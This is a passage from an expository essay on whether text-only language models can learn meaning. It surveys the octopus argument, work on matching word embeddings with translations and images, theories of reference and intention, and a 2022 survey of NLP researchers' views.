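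The proof is sound, but the difficulty it identifies isn't specific to text. Someone who could run these programs in a Python interpreter, but not look up m, would be in the same position, since each run would add one more true or false. The learner fails because it must be certain about infinitely many cases after checking finitely many, and experience of the world doesn't change that. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find what it needs in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows no errors, and they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They expect those to be harder, partly because the value of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

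Later work looked at entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) derives a test for entailment from a perfect model's probabilities, assuming that writers avoid redundancy. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that real models' probabilities predict entailment better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction to the theory, perhaps because people often restate things when explaining them.

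### Matching systems that learned separately

Entailment relates sentences to other sentences, so a learner could master it and still not know what a dog is. To connect words to dogs, it has to match the structure of language to the structure of the world. Translation systems that learn without translated sentences do something similar when they match one language to another. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their argument.

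The systems start with embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, like a position on a map. Words that people use in similar ways end up close together. An English map puts "dog" near "cat" and far from "invoice", and a French map does the same with "chien", "chat" and "facture", because French and English speakers talk about much the same world. A program can look for the rotation that makes one map fit the other and use it to produce a rough dictionary. It then improves its translations by translating sentences into the other language and back.

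In 2019, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre built a system of this kind. On the standard automatic score, it translated English into German slightly better than the winner of a 2014 competition whose entrants could use translated sentences. But in ten translation tasks that Kim, Graça and Ney ran in 2020, systems trained on just 50,000 translated sentence pairs beat every unsupervised system. The unsupervised systems did particularly badly when the two languages were dissimilar or their texts covered different subjects. Today's large language models translate well, but they don't settle the question, because their training text contains translations. Google researchers found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data for PaLM, a 2022 model.

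Even if the accuracy were equal, Bender and Koller could still object, because a translation system matches French words to English words, not to the things they stand for. But the partial success already undermines one defense of premise 3. The texts don't pair French words with English words, yet they contain enough information to work out many of the pairs. So the lack of word–object pairs in a model's data doesn't show that the data contain too little information to match words with objects.

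Anders Søgaard, one of Abdou's co-authors, makes this argument by imagining a radio with a single-pixel camera. The radio learns a map of how colour words relate to one another from talk shows, and a map of the colours themselves from its camera. It can work out which word goes with which colour by aligning the two maps, unless the colours are arranged so symmetrically that several alignments fit equally well.

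Søgaard's actual experiment gave the program more help. He took word embeddings from BERT and image embeddings from a vision model, and fitted a simple mapping between them using some words paired with their images. When he applied the mapping to images he had held back, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates in 68 percent of cases. This shows that the two sets of embeddings are arranged similarly, and the fit improved with larger language models. But the pairs supplied some grounding, so the experiment supports Michael's point about toeholds more than Søgaard's conclusion that no toehold is necessary. The vision model had also learned by sorting photographs into categories that people had chosen, which would make its embeddings more like a human's way of organizing what they see.

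Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, did without pairs. Their method compares distances. Let X<sub>ij</sub> be the distance between words i and j on the language map, and Y<sub>kl</sub> the distance between image categories k and l on the vision map. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the pairing π, which assigns each word to a category, that minimizes

Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (X<sub>ij</sub> − Y<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>)².

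Ten words can be matched one-to-one with ten categories in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the best models matched all ten correctly in a trial of this size. A classifier built on the same idea labelled 51.1 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 percent.

This comes close to Bender and Koller's photograph example, and it shows that their verdict on it was too strong. Text and unpaired images can contain enough information to connect some words with the right pictures. But the scale is still small. Schnaus and colleagues found good matches for many, but not all, sets of concepts, and developed a way to pick out sets that were likely to match. Their program also started with ten words and ten groups of pictures in which each word had a matching group. A learner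 with the whole dictionary and a pile of photographs would first have to find out which words have pictures. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) uses collections of models, instead of one for language and one for vision, to make matching without pairs more reliable.

Ramidi and Scharp consider why the maps might agree. The likeness could come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. If it comes from the methods, the match reveals little about what words mean. But if the maps agree because people and cameras encounter the same kinds of things, the match is what a learner needs to work out what words mean.

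A text-only model is still at a disadvantage compared with all of these systems because it has no second map. It may have a good map of the colour words, but without colours to match it to, it can't distinguish a map of colours from a map of something else with the same arrangement.

### Whether a match is enough

Williams objects that even a good match between two structures doesn't show that one represents the other, because such matches are easy to find and most mean nothing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog isn't thinking about asteroids. On the account Williams examines, an internal map represents something only if the system uses the map and succeeds at its task because of the match.

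A language model's map of colours might match the colours only because it matches how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours. If the model succeeds by tracking the words, then on this account its map represents facts about words.

What counts as success therefore matters. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone writes about it. A model trained only to predict text should keep answering "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word. The answer is now false, but it is right by the standard of the model's training. Williams thinks further training on human ratings can change that standard, because raters reject answers for being false.

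He leaves open the possibility that text-only models can represent more than text. Keeping track of the world might be an efficient way to predict what people write about it, and researchers can alter a model's internal map to test whether it does this. Chen and colleagues did so in 2023 with two models' maps of the Earth. When they moved a city's position on these maps away from its true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country it was in.

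That suggests the models use the map. But Williams argues that to show the models succeed because the map matches the Earth, researchers would also have to change how well it matches the statistics of place names and see which change hurts the models' performance more. They would also have to score the models on predicting likely text, because that is what these two models had learned to do. Chen and colleagues scored them on geography instead.

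## Whether meaning requires a link between words and the world

The dispute over premise 3 takes for granted premise 1, that meaning relates expressions to something outside language. Critics object that the argument depends heavily on this definition. If the meaning of "coconut" consisted of its relations to words like "palm" and "shell", text would contain that meaning, and a model would have nothing further to recover. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume rather than demonstrate that reference is the key to meaning.

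Bender and Koller require only that a standing meaning have some interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true. On their view, any account of meaning has to connect language to something outside language. This is plausible, since the truth of "there is a coconut on the beach" depends on what is on the beach.

But a truth test may not require the link to actual coconuts and sticks that Bender and Koller's argument needs. In formal semantics, a model of the world is a set of individuals, say {a, b, c}, with a rule that lists which individuals each word applies to. If "coconut" applies to a and b, and "ripe" applies to b, then "some coconut is ripe" is true in that model. Gubelmann (2024) points out in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that a, b and c are abstract objects, and nothing in the model ties them to real fruit. A learner might build such a model from text.

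### Three questions about a coconut

Suppose the octopus, posing as B, sends A the message "I ate a coconut today". Does the octopus know what "coconut" refers to well enough to pick one out of a pile of fruit? Can it work out what A wants when she writes about coconuts? Does its own message mean anything?

Whether a text has meaning is a separate question from whether the system that produced it understands that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, although the copier understands nothing. Bender and Koller's claim about learning concerns what a system understands and whether it can recover a speaker's intent. Many of the philosophers who reply to it are discussing the system's output, so they can disagree with Bender and Koller about whether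 the octopus's messages have meaning and still agree that the octopus has not learned meaning.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views by what they credit a model with. One candidate is inferential meaning, the part of a word's meaning that lies in its relations to other words, such as that a car is a vehicle. The other is reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. He finds five views and adds his own:

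| View | Inferential meaning? | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | None |
| Relations only | Yes | None |
| Matching | Yes | A likeness between the model's internal map and the world |
| Causal history | Yes | The people who used the words before |
| Feedback | Yes | People's responses during training, so only chatbots' words refer |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Both matching and causal history |

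Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the form-only group, but he doubts that anyone belongs there. Models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they have to generalize. A model that infers that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle must have learned the relation between the two words. He suspects that defenders of the form-only view would accept this but not call it meaning. That seems right about Bender and Koller, who granted that BERT had learned "something about meaning". The substantial disagreements are about reference and intent.

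### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role in a person's thinking, that is, from its relations to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or made by ants out of scent, though nobody learned the word by encountering all of these. Roughly, a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

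Text carries evidence of the relations between people's concepts because those concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that researchers can't tell from a model's training data or design alone whether it has meanings, and have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

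On this account, the octopus understands part of the meaning of "coconut". It may know that coconuts grow on palms, have hard shells and would make good ammunition for a catapult. It doesn't know what they look like, so it couldn't find one. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Those people had a concept of water, though a less complete one than a chemist's.

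Some critics point to words that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". Such words are a problem for the view that meaning is reference. But Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intents, which can concern things that exist only in the speaker's mind, so these examples don't count against their definition.

Words that do refer are also hard to explain through relations among concepts alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before either planet has chemists, people on both draw the same inferences with the word, yet they are talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can allow for this, because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some words. But if reference matters for "water", it presumably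 matters for "coconut" too, and part of the meaning of "coconut" then lies outside its relations to other words, as Bender and Koller said.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply a similar argument to "and", which looks like the easiest case because it refers to nothing. A logic student learns to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". An electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, but it doesn't assert anything. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that can be true or false, which they think a model's sentences cannot be. The argument shows that these two rules alone don't give "and" its meaning. It is less effective against Piantadosi and Hill, who think the sentences that "and" joins get their content from a much larger network of relations.

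### Words with a history

The matching view tries to derive reference from relations between words by aligning a model's map of words with a map of something else. Søgaard concedes that this yields only what he calls weak reference, a link to some representation of the world, such as the one inside a vision model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière object that linking one representation to another does not explain how either connects to the world.

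A different approach places the connection between words and the world outside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is still a false claim about Peano, while the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

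Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. So his knowledge can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Putnam and Saul Kripke, argue that it refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence got the name in the same way. Its input consists of strings that people have already used to refer to things, whether or not the model has access to that history.

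The octopus got the word "coconut" from A and B, who have handled coconuts. If it counts as a member of their speech community, its message refers to coconuts and is false, since it has never eaten one. Even then, the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, while they themselves ask only whether the model's words stand in that relation. Their argument therefore doesn't challenge Bender and Koller's claim about learning.

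Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because they leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community. According to Kripke, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker needs at most a very light, implicit version of this intention, of the kind a small child has.

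To show how little contact with the world a speaker needs in order to refer to things, they describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. If Izzy learned to write about Peano, most people would agree that he was referring to Peano. The case shows that a speaker can refer without having seen anything. But Izzy is a person, and readers will readily assume that a person intends to refer, while it is in doubt whether a model does.

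Søgaard's main objection is that a historical connection to past speakers is too easy to acquire. A model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would have the same connection as one that had learned a great deal. This would be decisive against a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen offer a theory of reference, and the Luke example is meant to show that reference is easy. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts their point about history but finds it incomplete because it doesn't explain how a model selects the right associations in context, such as when distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

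### What feedback adds

Mollo and Millière require more than a history of use. To explain what makes a system's internal state represent something, they draw on theories that philosophers developed for brains. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function, so that it can succeed or fail. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. In the same way, cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when they respond to an edge that isn't there.

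A text-only model meets the first condition indirectly, because its training text comes from people who were in contact with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium in the same way. The second condition is harder to meet, because the obvious function of a model's internal states is to predict the next word, and the right prediction can be a false statement, as in Williams's example of Warsaw.

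Mollo and Millière, like Williams, think that training on human ratings can change this. If raters always prefer the more accurate answer, training strengthens certain internal states because those states help the model get facts right. The states then acquire the function of tracking the facts, even if the model still makes mistakes. But if raters can't check an answer and choose the one that sounds right, they select for states that track what people find convincing.

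In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) doubts that such a late adjustment can matter so much, because it leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged. Mollo and Millière answer a similar objection from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod by distinguishing why a model performs well, which earlier training explains, from what counts as success, which a small later change can still alter. This reply is fair, but it also shows that the argument is modest, since feedback can give existing states a new function without teaching the model anything about coconuts.

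In a more ingenious objection, Søgaard imagines a model that already converses so well that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The original and "trained" versions are identical, yet on the feedback view only the trained version's words refer. If people copied both and posted them online, there would be thousands of identical files, some meaningful and some not, which Søgaard finds absurd.

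Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in this way. They say that if a model got its parameters by pure chance, its states would represent nothing. This view is not so strange, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. Søgaard's example challenges the idea that reference can come only from feedback, but Mollo and Millière no longer hold that view, if they ever did. In the current version of their paper, they argue that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough for reference.

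Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found that its internal states encoded which squares each player held, and that altering those states to flip a piece changed the model's predictions to fit the new position. Mollo and Millière conclude that the states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it was an efficient way to predict moves. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, since most text follows much looser rules than a game does. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that models understand anything.

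Søgaard's view combines internal maps with causal history. He thinks maps are the more natural explanation for colour words and history for names. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but it leaves open what happens when the two conflict. Luke's picture of Peano matches Gödel, yet when he uses the name "Peano" he still refers to Peano, because of the name's causal history. The combined view needs a rule for deciding between maps and history for a word like "coconut", which has both a rich set of relations and a long history of use.

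### Output without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these routes. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that models don't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. What she meant by "bat" therefore depends on her, not on the most natural interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, and something has to determine which language the speaker is using.

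The intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model lacks even this. It stores "bat" as a single list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and its training rewards it only for predicting pieces of text. They call the meaning that readers find in its output ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Readers can still learn from the output, as they could from a lucky trail in the sand.

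This is close to Bender and Koller's account of how A interprets "Cool idea, great job!" It implies that "I ate a coconut today" means nothing if the octopus is only producing a likely reply. But the octopus is a poor stand-in for a model here, because it sends messages out of a desire for company, and being sociable is one of the intents that Bender and Koller recognize. If the octopus also realized that the signals were a language, it could intend "coconut" to mean whatever A and B mean by it, which would meet Kripke's condition.

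The case against models is weaker than the case about Sita. The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. Schüle explains that current models then represent a word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". A model trained on prediction may also still represent things other than text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond systematically to the things they are about, and implicit intentions as connections from such units to behaviour. Othello-GPT's internal states come close to meeting this description, since they correspond to squares on a board and affect its moves. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model has similar states for coconuts.

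### Norms in place of links

Gubelmann thinks the search for a link between words and the world rests on a mistaken view of language, in which words are labels that get their meaning from the things they correspond to. Gubelmann follows a pragmatist tradition that includes Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, in which language is a social practice and meaning comes from the norms for using it correctly. English speakers have rules for when someone may say "This is a dog", but nobody has such rules for "Tkr br drkg", so on this view only the first has a meaning.

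People who follow norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. On this theory, the octopus that has listened to islanders discuss bears has learned how to use "bear" when giving advice, and it needs no further connection between the word and the animal. Gubelmann adds that the theory predicts no limit in principle to what models can do with language, and that their performance since 2020 supports this prediction over Bender and Koller's.

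That performance counts against the behavioural claim, but it doesn't settle which theory of meaning is right. Norms also depend on the world more than Gubelmann suggests. One norm for "This is a coconut" is that speakers should say it of coconuts and not of mangoes. The octopus can learn from text that this norm exists, but to follow it on the beach it would have to tell coconuts from mangoes. The theory does establish that many other norms, such as those for explaining, advising and drawing conclusions, don't require this ability.

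### How researchers divided in 2022

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that, with sufficient data and computing power, a model that learns from nothing but text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Among those who took a side, 51 percent agreed. On average, respondents had predicted that 49 percent would.

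Agreement rose to 67 percent for models that also learn from images or other data. For text-only models, 58 percent of men agreed compared with 37 percent of women, and 61 percent of respondents in the United States agreed compared with 31 percent of those in Europe. Americans made up 58 percent of the respondents but about 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, so the overall figure may overstate support among researchers worldwide.

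The survey did not define "understand", and "some non-trivial sense" is a weak requirement. Researchers could have agreed whether they thought models' words refer to things in the world or have only inferential meaning. Only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some respondents therefore seem to have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that no written test could show that it had.
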